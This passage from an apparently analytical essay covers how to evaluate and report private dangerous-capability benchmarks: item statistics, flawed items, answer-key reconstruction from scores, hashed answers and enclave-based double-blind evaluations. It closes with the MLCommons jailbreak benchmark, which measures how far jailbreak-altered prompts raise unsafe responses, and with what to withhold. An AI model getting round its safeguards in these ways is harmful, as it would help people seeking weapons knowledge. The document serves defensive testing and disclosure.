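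The group computed both statistics for 567 items of the general-knowledge test MMLU, using 66 models from before November 2023. One item had a discrimination of 0.84. Two others had values near zero or below it, and on these some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models. On each of the 144 hardest items, models averaged less than 20 per cent, which is worse than guessing on four-option questions, and the mean discrimination of those items was about zero. Wrong answer keys, tempting wrong options, or models that failed to give their answer in the expected form would each explain this.

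MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, did better on discrimination. But 72 newer models averaged 80 per cent or more on at least 373 of the 1,000 items tested, so a large part of the test no longer does much to distinguish between them.

Anyone with the response matrix could have computed all of these numbers without seeing a question, but could not have explained them from the matrix alone. Jiang and colleagues suggest that low discrimination may have causes such as ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key, irrelevant clues or a skill that the rest of the test barely covers. Someone has to read the item to tell which cause applies.

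These statistics also require results from many models. When the group repeatedly drew 72 models at random from a pool of 122, the ranking of items by discrimination hardly changed, although the standard error for a single item averaged 0.07. Private tests often have results from only a dozen models. With that few, an item with a good true discrimination of 0.4 would get a negative estimate about one time in ten, so six items in a sound 60-item test could easily look faulty.

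### Three clusters of animals

The archive's most striking example is Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of reasoning puzzles. The task is meant to test basic deduction. In a typical item, the premises are that sheep and wolves are afraid of mice, mice are afraid of wolves, and Emily is a wolf. The question is what Emily is afraid of, and the answer is "mouse".

Jiang and colleagues looked for groups of items on which the same models tend to succeed. They used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many items by a few underlying factors, and then grouped items that depended on the factors in similar ways. If the task measured one skill, the items should not split into sharply separate groups. They split into three, which match the correct answers almost perfectly:

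| Group of items | Answer is "wolf" | Answer is "sheep" | Answer is "cat" | Answer is "mouse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0 | 221 | 225 |
| Second | 326 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

(The counts add up to 1,021, although the paper gives the number of items as 1,000.) Models' scores on this task evidently differ partly because the models tend to name different animals. By these counts, a model that always answered "wolf" would score about 33 per cent without deducing anything.

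The clusters come entirely from the scores, so they would appear in a matrix without text. But an outsider who saw three groups of items might reasonably conclude that the task measures three kinds of reasoning. The answer key rules that out, and the questions add little. A tester could so make the same check on a private multiple-choice test and publish a table like this one, with codes in place of the answers. The table would reveal a dozen counts and show readers whether the clusters follow the position of the correct option.

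The group's analysis of MMLU-Pro needed more of the items' text. It found four main factors, which seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning more than school subjects. To name them, the group gave GPT-5 the 100 items most closely tied to each factor, then revised its labels by hand. An outsider with only the scores could have found the factors and correlated them with results on other benchmarks, but could not have named them. The owner of a hazardous test would have to name the factors in-house or send the items to an AI developer.

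### Finding faulty items

In *Fantastic Bugs*, Truong and colleagues used statistics of this kind to search for faulty items. If the total score is a sufficient statistic for ability, the Rasch model holds, and no two items should be negatively correlated across models. An item that tends to correlate negatively with the others is therefore suspect. The procedure ranks items by how well they agree with the rest and passes the worst to an expert.

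They first tried three such measures on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems in which earlier reviewers had judged 88 of 997 questions invalid. All three found invalid questions faster than two simpler methods, one of which flags items that models disagree about. No measure found every invalid question, and each missed different ones.

They then applied one measure to nine benchmarks, and reviewers examined the 50 items it flagged as most suspicious in each. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical tests, a native speaker reviewed the Thai one, and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment reviewed the mathematics items. For some factual subjects, the reviewers relied on public sources such as Wikipedia. On the benchmark where the measure was most accurate, 42 of the 50 flagged items had real flaws.

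Even a random sample of GSM8K would contain many invalid questions. When the group inspected the first 100, about 30 per cent were invalid, nearly all because of grading errors. Against that baseline, the 84 per cent shows that the ranking clearly helps, but by less than a comparison with the 88 previously known cases would suggest.

The faults are often mundane. One GSM8K grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question itself wrote prices with cents. In a Thai exam, scanning software had changed the numeral seven to a three, which removed the correct answer from the options. Such errors can badly distort a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. On a dangerous-capability test, a grader that rejects correct answers would make a capable model look safe.

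Flagging suspicious items requires only the response matrix and takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 items. Confirming a fault requires the question and the answer key, and confirming a grading error also requires the models' responses. For a private test, outsiders could therefore flag items using a matrix without the item text and send the tester the column numbers. The tester's own experts could then read those items and report what they found.

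This would be harder than it was on public benchmarks. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, far more than most private tests have. Refusals could also distort the results. If the strongest models have the best safeguards, they may refuse the most hazardous items while weaker models answer them. Counting refusals as failures would then give those items negative discrimination, and the procedure would flag the items that matter most. The tester should mark refusals separately in the matrix and leave them out when computing discrimination.

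### Faults that need more than the scores

Even a complete response matrix can't show which questions models can answer from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing hazardous knowledge from training data, tested for this in the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP, a benchmark published by Li and colleagues. Three models saw only the four answer options for each question. They chose correctly between 50 and 55 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. All three were right on 405 of the questions, whereas independent guessing would have produced about 20.

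One model trained without filtering scored 73 per cent on those 405 questions and 43 per cent on the rest, for an overall score of 53 per cent. Part of that overall score reflects skill at spotting which option looks right, but a reader would take it as a measure of biological knowledge.

This example supports Jiang and colleagues' case, since outsiders could find the fault only because the questions were public. The owner of a private test would have to look for it herself, which takes one extra run and produces a single percentage that reveals no item text.

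A test with sound items can also measure something other than its stated subject. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Its average rank correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning tests (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23).

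The group found a likely reason by reading the items. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

The ranking check needs only one total per model on each benchmark. A tester with a private virology test could run it on some of the models whose scores Desai and colleagues have released, then compare the rankings. If her test ranked the models the same way general science tests do, readers would have little reason to treat a high score as evidence of specifically hazardous knowledge. She should choose comparison tests with the same grading method, because the study found that benchmarks graded by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. Desai and colleagues also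 warn that a poor result is a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, not proof that it is invalid.

### Do the replies hold for hazardous items?

Jiang and colleagues answer the objections that open release worsens contamination and takes too much work. They have ordinary benchmarks in mind, and the limits they discuss are privacy, licensing and contamination. They ask for release whenever it is "legally and ethically feasible". A tester whose test questions concern weapons could truthfully say that this condition isn't met, and the paper offers little guidance on what to release instead.

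The paper also argues that developers can filter test items out of their training data only if they know what the items are. That is a good reason to publish the items of a mathematics test. With hazardous items, misuse is a greater worry than contamination, and people who would misuse a published item have no interest in filtering it. The paper's other point about contamination, that item-level results help outsiders investigate suspected cases, applies much better to hazardous items. If a new model suddenly solves a block of very hard items while still failing easier ones, the pattern will show in a matrix of item-level results even when the text of the items is withheld.

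The paper also proposes three kinds of controlled release. The first is an embargo, under which the tester publishes items after a fixed period, such as one evaluation cycle. By then a mathematics item has served most of its purpose, but a method of evading DNA screening may be just as dangerous as before. Embargoes make more sense for some cyber items, such as those built on a software flaw that has since been patched, though the technique may still work on other software.

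Under a hold-out design, the tester publishes some items and keeps the rest private, as METR does with its time-horizon tasks. Comparing scores on the two parts can reveal contamination, provided they are similar in difficulty and content, as Jiang and colleagues note. The owner of a hazardous test would naturally publish the least hazardous items, so the two parts would differ, and a gap in scores might mean only that the private items are harder. The owner could reduce this problem by publishing older models' scores on each part, so that a new model's gap could be compared with theirs.

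Verified access, which lets approved researchers see the items under agreed terms, is the most promising of the three for hazardous material. The paper's version relies on registration and usage terms, with identity or affiliation checks where warranted. That would be too weak for a working protocol, so the tester would need to vet people more thoroughly and probably have them read the items on her premises. A few outsiders could then confirm what was wrong with a flagged item, but everyone else would have to trust them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well any of these controls work in practice.

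On workload, they reply that models have already produced the responses, so nobody has to run the models again. The remaining work is mostly converting, checking and uploading files. For hazardous tests, this leaves out the largest task, which is having experts read the responses before release. But a response matrix contains no response text, so their reply holds almost completely for the matrix.

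### Checks that a tester can run and publish

Many of the faults in this section came to light through calculations that the tester could do herself and report in a few numbers:

| Question | What the tester needs | What she could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Do stronger models do better on each item? | Response matrix | Number of items in each band of difficulty and discrimination |
| Do clusters of items follow the answer key? | Matrix and key | Table of clusters by coded answer |
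| Are the suspicious items really faulty? | Matrix, items and responses | Numbers flagged, read and confirmed, by type of fault |
| Can models answer without the question? | One extra run | Accuracy with only the answer options |
| Does the test rank models like others on its subject? | Totals on private and public tests | Average rank correlation with each group of tests |

Jiang and colleagues' appendix has a good template for the first row. It gives the number of items and their mean discrimination for each of five difficulty bands, and the number of items whose discrimination is undefined because every model had the same score. This summarizes a 1,000-item test in eleven numbers. The tester should also report how many items had negative discrimination, since a mean can hide them, and how many models she used.

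She also needs a rule for handling bad items, and she should choose it before seeing how it changes the results. Otherwise she could lower a model's score by discarding items it happened to solve. As a precedent from human testing, *Automated item evaluation* (2026) lists the criteria by which one testing programme rejects items without further review. An item fails if its correlation with the total score is 0.05 or less, or if a wrong option has a higher correlation with the total than the right one does. The second criterion is good for catching a wrong answer key, but it requires a record of which option each model chose, which a right-or-wrong matrix doesn't contain.

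The same programme rejects any item that fewer than 3 per cent of people answer correctly. A dangerous-capability tester shouldn't copy that rule, because an item that no current model can solve may give warning when a later model can. Whatever rule she adopts, she can publish each model's total with and without the rejected items.

Run settings can usually be published too, apart from any sensitive prompts, though evaluators of public benchmarks rarely publish them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Outsiders can't fill such gaps on a private test by running the model themselves.

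If the tester releases only figures she computed herself instead of the matrix, readers must trust her arithmetic and can't run checks she didn't think of. For example, someone had to think of comparing the bAbI clusters with the animals. With the matrix, outsiders could look for unexpected patterns themselves, though they might also learn more about the items than she intended.

The distribution of discrimination is still especially useful to release, because it helps show whether the total should be the headline figure. The model totals and the counts of how many models solved each item are enough to refit the Rasch model, but not to check whether it was the right model to fit. Items A and C in the first example have the same count, yet weaker models do better than stronger ones on one of them. A reader with those totals and counts can simulate the Rasch model and compare the spread of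 discrimination it predicts for that number of models with the published distribution. If far more items have negative values than in the simulation, the total is losing information about ability, or some of the items are broken.

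## What scores and hashed answers can reveal about a private test

How much outsiders can learn about a private test from its scores depends mainly on who chooses the answers that are scored. If the tester runs the models herself and publishes a fixed set of figures, outsiders see neither the items nor the answers and cannot ask for more figures. If outsiders can repeatedly submit answers and see the scores, they can choose each new set of answers to learn more about the answer key, which is much harder to control.

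### When outsiders can submit answers

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, works in the second way. Participants get the test questions without the correct answers, submit their own and receive a score. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it ran a private test on its own computers and sent the answers to the tester for marking. It would already have the questions, so only the answer key would still be secret.

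A single score reveals little of the answer key. A score on 60 true-or-false questions can take only 61 values, so it carries about 6 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The key contains 60 bits, so an outsider needs at least eleven scores to work it out completely.

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, considered a database that lists one secret yes-or-no value per person. They proved that an outsider who receives approximate counts over many overlapping groups of people can recover almost all of the values. The key to a true-or-false test is the same kind of list, and a score is a count. Each count rules out the lists that would have produced a very different count, so after enough counts only lists close to the true one remain.

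*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the two main results. In the first, an outsider who gets a count for every possible group can recover about 80 per cent of the secret values, even if each count is wrong by up to 5 per cent of the number of people. This takes 2ⁿ counts for n people, or more than a billion billion for 60. The second result is more worrying in practice because it needs far fewer counts. If the errors are well below √n, a number of counts proportional to n is enough to recover nearly all the values. On a 60-item test, √n is about 8 items, so scores that were each off by an item or two would probably give little protection. Some of the same researchers recovered data from Diffix, a family of commercial systems that added less noise than the theory calls for.

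An outsider who submits a model and never sees the questions cannot recover the key in this way, but can still inflate the model's reported score by submitting many versions and publicising the best. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and published only the strongest. If 27 equally good models took a 60-item test and their results were unrelated, the best would score about 12 percentage points above its true level by luck.

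### Rounding, submission limits and noise

The simplest defence is to round each score. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places and limited how often people could submit. Blum and Hardt (2015) examined these rules in *The Ladder* and proved that rounding cannot stop a participant from inflating a score unless the steps are wider than about 1/√n, where n is the number of questions behind the score. That means steps of more than 1.6 percentage points with 4,000 questions, and about 13 points with 60. With 13-point steps, two models that scored 60 and 70 per cent would both appear as 65. Rounding distorts a single score less than a comparison: 13-point steps raise the standard error of 41 out of 60 from 6.0 points to about 7.1.

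Limiting submissions does not make the reported scores less precise. In Blum and Hardt's analysis, the possible score inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so allowing 10 instead of 100 reduces it by a factor of about three. However, the developer can no longer track a dangerous skill through training or repeat a run after fixing a fault in its own setup. Scale AI, a data company that runs the SEAL leaderboards, also blocks models that may already have been exposed to its prompts.

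The tester can instead add a random number to each score. By Dinur and Nissim's second result, this noise has to be comparable to √n to have much effect. On a 60-item test, noise with a standard deviation of √n items, or 13 points, would raise the standard error of our 41 out of 60 from 6 points to 14. A 4,000-item test would lose much less precision, because the same rule adds only 1.6 points of noise. The tester should return the same noisy score whenever someone resubmits the same answers, so that they can't average the noise away, and should publish the size of the noise so that readers can widen their intervals.

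Cohen and colleagues show with a simple example that preventing reconstruction does not guarantee secrecy. If the tester scores everyone on a secret random half of the items, outsiders might still learn the whole answer key for that half, even though they can learn nothing about the rest. Differential privacy, a stricter standard that grew out of Dinur and Nissim's work, limits how much any single record, which for a test would be one item, can change the chance of any published result.

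### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's Ladder method gives participants fewer scores instead of less accurate ones. If a submission beats the participant's best score so far by a set margin, the participant receives the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the participant sees the old best score again. With a margin of 5 points, a participant can learn of only about twenty improvements, however often they submit, and cannot use small random differences between scores to guide later submissions.

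In a simulated attack on a test with 4,000 answers, scores under Kaggle's rules quickly became inflated, while scores under the Ladder stayed within the range expected by chance. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle. They used a version that automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the paired difference between a submission and an earlier one.

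The mathematical guarantee is weak for short tests. By Blum and Hardt's formula, a tester who used 5-point margins and accepted 100 submissions would need roughly 40,000 items to be 95 per cent sure that the reported best score was within 10 points of the true best score. This is a worst-case figure, and the simulation suggests that the method usually does far better, but little can be guaranteed for a 60-item test. The guarantee is weaker still when participants hold extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

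Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep rankings accurate rather than to protect the answer key, so participants still learn something from each new score and a little each time a new score is withheld. The reported score also can never fall, so a developer that had removed hazardous knowledge from its model could not use the Ladder to show that the removal had worked. The tester could restart the Ladder for each new model, but each restart would reveal another score.

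### Fixed figures for models the tester ran

If outsiders cannot submit anything, most of this danger disappears. No collection of scores can reproduce a question's wording, because the wording never enters the calculation. Labels are a different matter. Imagine a secret exam for pastry cooks, with these results for one AI model:

| Category | Items | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 20 | 15 |
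| Cakes | 20 | 14 |
| Chocolate | 17 | 12 |
| Laminated dough | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 41 |

Readers can learn from the row showing 0 of 3 on laminated dough, the layered dough in croissants, that the examiners consider the technique important enough for three questions and that the model failed them all. In a weapons test, a row like this would reveal a technique that experts regard as a real obstacle, and a score of 3 of 3 would show people which model to ask about it. The row is also nearly worthless as evidence of the model's ability, since a model with a true success rate of 63 per cent could plausibly fail all three items.

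Deleting the row doesn't help if the others remain, because anyone can subtract them from the total. A footnote saying that the model scored 41 of 57 "without laminated dough" would reveal the same zero. The tester can accidentally do the same by publishing totals with and without a rejected item, or before and after replacing a leaked one. If only one item changed, subtraction gives the model's result on it, though this matters only if readers know what the item was about.

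Statistical offices have the same problem with tables about people and firms. Many set a minimum group size, often between three and ten, and withhold or merge any smaller group. When they withhold one number, they usually withhold a second so that nobody can recover the first by subtraction. They may also treat a group of any size as risky if everyone in it gave the same answer. The owner of the pastry exam could merge the last two rows and publish 12 of 20 for "chocolate and dough". She would lose the separate result for chocolate, but hardly any useful information about dough.

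A minimum group size protects people because each person is harder to pick out in a larger group. It does not make the name of a dangerous technique safer to print, and a row with 30 items would be more informative than one with three. The tester still needs an expert to read the labels and a neutral code to replace each sensitive one, like "CA-1" in BioTIER.

Outsiders can also combine fixed tables to reconstruct the data behind them. In 2018, the US Census Bureau demonstrated a large reconstruction attack, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. If a tester publishes dozens of overlapping subtotals, outsiders could similarly rebuild part of the response matrix.

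The matrix reveals more if some of the items are already public, as they were in FUSE. An outsider could run the same models on public questions and look for a question whose pattern of right and wrong answers matches a column. A match would be much more convincing with sixty models than with twelve, where many matches would be coincidences because very easy and very hard items share just a few patterns. The outsider would then know which public questions to train a model on, though they would learn no wording that wasn't already public. Before releasing the matrix, the tester can try the same matching and either remove the columns that match or openly identify those items.

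### Publishing the questions with hashed answers

Some testers may want outsiders to run the test without giving them the answer key. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes publishing the questions in full and each answer as a hash, a string of characters computed from the answer from which nobody can feasibly recover it. A developer would hash its model's answer and check whether it matched the published hash, just as websites check a typed password against a stored hash.

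In Bricman's protocol, several experts write questions, hash their answers, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor. The auditor passes each question to the other experts, who hash their answers in the same way, and keeps only the questions on which enough experts' hashes agree. The auditor never sees a readable answer. The experts also mix the text of each question into the hash of its answer, so an attacker cannot prepare one table of hashed answers and use it for every question.

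Changing one character of an answer changes its whole hash, so each question must have one correct answer in one exact form. This rules out many of the most important tasks. For example, a correct script for the laboratory robot in ABC-Bench could take many different forms. A hashmark would also publish the prompts, and the prompt in ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion task is itself sensitive.

The answers must also be hard to guess, because an outsider can hash every candidate and look for a match. Bricman therefore recommends a slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. At that speed, an attacker could try all four options of a multiple-choice question in four minutes, or all 118 chemical elements in less than two hours. With a thousand cores, an attacker could try a million candidates in under 17 hours.

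A language model makes guessing far more efficient. Even if its first answer is seldom right, a list of a hundred guesses may include the right one, which can then be identified by checking each guess against the published hash. Bricman accepts this weakness but argues that a hashmark only needs to ensure that recovering the answers takes more resources than finding them in other ways. He also suggests that a model that finds the answer within a hundred attempts already has some of the knowledge.

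Test questions can be an information hazard even when their answers are hidden. Bricman warns that the questions may draw attention to particular subjects, and that visible secrecy may make people more curious. He considers diluting the test with many less sensitive questions, but this makes the score hard to interpret. If a tenth of the questions are high-stakes, a model could score 90 per cent while missing all of them, or 10 per cent by answering only those correctly.

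Readers would also have to trust the score the developer reports, because nobody else can run a model the developer keeps private. Bricman hopes that cryptographic proofs will eventually solve this. He describes the protocol but does not build a test with it, and no hashmark on a dangerous subject has become widely known since.

### Hiding both the items and the model

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, aim to hide the questions as well, even from the developer whose model answers them. Their open-source platform supports five ways of running a private test:

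| Method | Who can see the items besides their owner | Who can see the model besides its developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the model and answers queries | The developer | Nobody |
| The tester downloads an open model | Nobody | Anyone |
| A trusted third party runs both | The third party | The third party |
| Both go into a secure enclave | Nobody | Nobody |
| The two sides use a cryptographic protocol | Nobody | The tester sees its architecture but not its weights |

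A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Rajore and colleagues found that running the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in an enclave took about 1 per cent longer per question than on an ordinary computer. With the cryptographic protocol, each question took 12 seconds instead of 0.05, and the two sides had to exchange about 39 gigabytes.

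Later evaluations have used enclaves, but apparently not TRUCE itself. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes the privacy software PySyft. The trial put no confidential data at risk because it used GPT-2 and a set of biology questions, both already public.

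*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had run confidential tests on Google DeepMind's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, used unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

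*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running before either side uploads anything. Each side checks that this is the software they agreed on. Both then approve the evaluation code and decide who receives the results. At this step, they could also specify exactly which summary statistics leave the enclave, such as a histogram of success counts.

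The pilot did not achieve full mutual secrecy. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude against them. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the service that verified the enclave, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that using this service meant placing more trust in Google. They report no scores, so the pilot is evidence only that the procedure can run. They expect legal agreements and code review to slow such evaluations more than computing costs do, and the largest models will need clusters of enclaves.

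NIST has announced a collaboration with OpenMined to run evaluations with PySyft. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing enclave results in a public registry so that users can check they are using the model that passed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that hiding the items also guards against deliberate contamination. A developer that received a score after every run could still adapt its models to the test by trial and error, so limits on submissions matter inside an enclave too.

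Outsiders also need some assurance that the hidden items are good. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor read a random sample. If 100 sampled items are all sound, the auditor can conclude that at least 95 per cent of the test is sound, with less than a 1 per cent chance of error. The owner first gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment to each item, so that she can't swap items later without being detected. Sampling works less well for short tests. If 3 of 60 items are faulty, an auditor who reads 20 of them will miss all three 29 per cent of the time, and will have seen a third of the test.

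### Private content with a public design

Most private tests will not run in an enclave soon, so readers must judge them by what their makers disclose. Truong and colleagues, a Stanford-led group, recommend in their paper on private benchmarks that test makers keep the content private but publish the design, which covers the ability a test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT comes close to this, since its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

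NIST's long-running test of face-recognition software is a better precedent for releasing summary statistics. NIST keeps its test images secret, often even after an evaluation ends, but publishes standard error rates and analyses of demographic bias. Any company can submit an algorithm, and NIST has no commercial interest in the outcome. Scale AI also describes its methods publicly, but it sells training data to some of the developers whose models it ranks. Truong and colleagues warn that tasks in this data may resemble those in the tests, which would give Scale AI's clients an advantage.

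The proposal would keep the aggregation rule private, which is inconsistent with its call for public scoring criteria and a clear account of how testers derive their scores. To support secrecy, the paper cites economic research in which an employer tells workers that it will choose at random between two sets of weights for judging their performance. Because the workers don't know which set will apply, they have to spread their effort across all the tasks.

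A dangerous-capability tester could get much of this benefit while still showing readers how she calculated the total. She could announce two sets of weights in advance, choose between them at random after the models have run, and publish the chosen set with the scores. The developer would not know beforehand which skills to suppress most.

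## MLCommons and the results it withheld

MLCommons, the industry consortium that supplied unreleased prompts for the Google DeepMind pilot, has withheld some results from a test of its own. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) names all eight AI systems tested and reports each system's overall result, but not its results for individual hazards, such as weapons or privacy.

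The benchmark measures how well a system's safeguards work when people try to get round them. It has 24 prompts in each of 11 hazard categories. A system answers each prompt as written, then versions altered by known jailbreak methods. An automated judge built from language models marks every response as safe or unsafe. The resilience gap is the percentage of unsafe responses to the altered prompts minus the percentage for the original prompts. Across all eight systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.1 to 18.7 per cent, a gap of 7.6 points.

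### What MLCommons published

| | All hazards and attacks together | By hazard | By category of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems together | Published | Published | Published |
| Each system | Published | Withheld | Withheld |

Maple and colleagues also withhold the altered prompts, the specific attacks and the code. They publish the judge's marking rules and error rates, but not its component models or their instructions, because developers could then tune a system to get good marks from the judge. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the complete records under controlled conditions. So far, one member organisation has reviewed how the attacks were implemented.

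The version 1.0 results are more open than those of version 0.5. In version 0.5, MLCommons hid the names of all 39 systems it tested and described the judge's error rates as not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. The eight systems in version 1.0 are all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and their providers could decline publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking. No provider declined, so the eight are not a flattering selection made after the results came in.

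### What the pooled figures give away

Some of the pooled percentages reveal exact counts. Eight systems answering 24 prompts give 192 responses per hazard, so the published 3.65 per cent for plainly worded requests about indiscriminate weapons means that the judge marked seven responses as unsafe, and at least one system had no unsafe responses. For violent crimes the figure is 1.56 per cent, or three responses, so at least five systems had none. The figures do not show which systems these were.

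Under attack, the share of unsafe responses to weapons prompts rose to 17.85 per cent. That average could come from eight systems that each failed about 18 per cent of the time, or from one that failed every time and seven that averaged 6 per cent. Each system's overall result does little to narrow this down, because weapons prompts are only an eleventh of the test. A system with an overall unsafe rate above about 9 per cent could in principle have failed on all of them.

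The withheld results by hazard are 88 figures, one for each system on each hazard. Readers have the average for each system and for each hazard. If each system's weakness and each hazard's difficulty added up, as ability and difficulty do in the Rasch model, an outsider could estimate all 88 figures from those averages. The estimates would be worst for a system with an unusual weakness on one hazard. An attacker would most like to find that weakness, and a company choosing a system would want to know about it so it could avoid the risk.

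Pooling also makes progress hard to track. The average gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.6 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement, because the systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. If the pooled figure for weapons is lower in the next version, readers won't know whether systems got safer or a weak one left the panel. MLCommons could recalculate the old average using only the systems in both versions. But if only one system had left, anyone could work out its result from the original and recalculated averages.

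### Why MLCommons held the rest back

Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible. They judged the materials by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. For each hazard, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible that harm would be, and whether the content has any lawful use. They also considered whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

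The indiscriminate weapons category did poorly on several of these criteria. The worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge is one of the main barriers to causing them. MLCommons expects never to publish more detailed results for this category than those pooled across all systems.

Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts advised that results for each system would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future. The decision to publish therefore depended both on the severity of the hazard and on whether people outside the industry could use the figures to protect someone. With weapons, the people best placed to act on a system's result are its developer and a few government bodies, and MLCommons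 could inform them privately.

MLCommons also adopted a condition suggested by one member organisation, that results this sensitive should come with margins of error. Version 1.0 can't provide these for an individual system's results on each hazard. With only 24 prompts, a system that gave no unsafe response to the plain versions could still have a true unsafe rate as high as 12 per cent. Altering the prompts in many ways produces more responses, but they all still come from the same 24 prompts.

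The judge is a bigger problem. When the team compared it with human markers, it passed 16.4 per cent of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe responses as unsafe. Those error rates cannot hold for the benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9 per cent of safe responses would report at least that share as unsafe even for a perfectly safe system, and no hazard category exceeded 23 per cent. The human-marked responses were presumably harder to judge than most, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the results. The human marks may also be unreliable, since markers disagree and a single person marked 819 of the 859 comparison responses.

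MLCommons did publish the overall results for each system, which came from the same judge. Averaging over 264 prompts instead of 24 reduces the random error from the choice of prompts by a factor of about three, but it does not reduce the judge's errors. Maple and colleagues tell readers not to treat the unsafe rates as precise. They rely more on grades, which compare each system with a reference system and are meant to offset part of the error that all systems share.

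This works less well than it sounds. Suppose the reference system is truly unsafe 5 per cent of the time and another system 20 per cent. The second is four times as bad, which corresponds to a grade of "Poor". If the judge also flags a tenth of the safe responses from both, the measured rates will be 14.5 and 28 per cent. The second system will then appear less than twice as bad and be graded "Fair". Three named systems appeared safer under attack than before, and Maple and colleagues can't yet say whether this is due to the systems or the judge. Their condition about margins of error arguably applies to these overall gaps too.

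### Danger and imprecision

MLCommons thus had two separate grounds for withholding results, and they apply to different things:

| Withheld | Ground | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons results for each system | Danger and imprecision | Nothing planned |
| Results for each system on the other ten hazards | Imprecision | Reliable margins of error |
| Results for each system by category of attack | Imprecision | Reliable margins of error |
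| Altered prompts, specific attacks and code | Danger, and the risk that developers train on them | Nothing planned |

More data would remove imprecision as a reason to withhold the results, provided it included many more human-marked responses as well as more prompts. MLCommons plans a larger marked set and a new judge, starting with version 1.1. But better data would also make publishing the results more dangerous, because a more reliable ranking would be more useful to someone choosing a system to misuse.

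How much danger a ranking of open-weight systems adds is debatable, because an attacker can already download all eight and try them. For weapons, though, testing the systems takes someone who can tell a useful answer from a wrong one, and a ranking would spare the attacker that work. The harm would also last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends warning those who can fix a vulnerability before disclosing it more widely, but the developer of an open-weight system can fix only the next version, not the copies people have already downloaded.

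A tester who withholds a figure should say which reason applies. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the figure is alarming or merely unreliable, and a developer might use either reason to hide an embarrassing result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, would allow redactions to protect sensitive information, but not merely because findings are unfavourable to the developer. Testers can most easily show that they haven't hidden results for that reason by setting the rule for withholding results before anyone sees them. MLCommons circulated its proposed approach together with preliminary results, and its authors include a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose parent company made two of the eight systems. Nothing suggests that anyone tailored the rule to the results, but setting it in advance would have avoided the question.

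### What carries over to capability tests

This benchmark measures how often a system gives unsafe responses, not what it is capable of. For most hazards, the judge marks a response as unsafe if it gives actionable help or merely treats the harmful act as acceptable, so the 17.85 per cent for weapons is not the share of responses that would have helped someone build a weapon. A capability test, by contrast, tries to remove the effect of safeguards. For example, the filter for biological content was off when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

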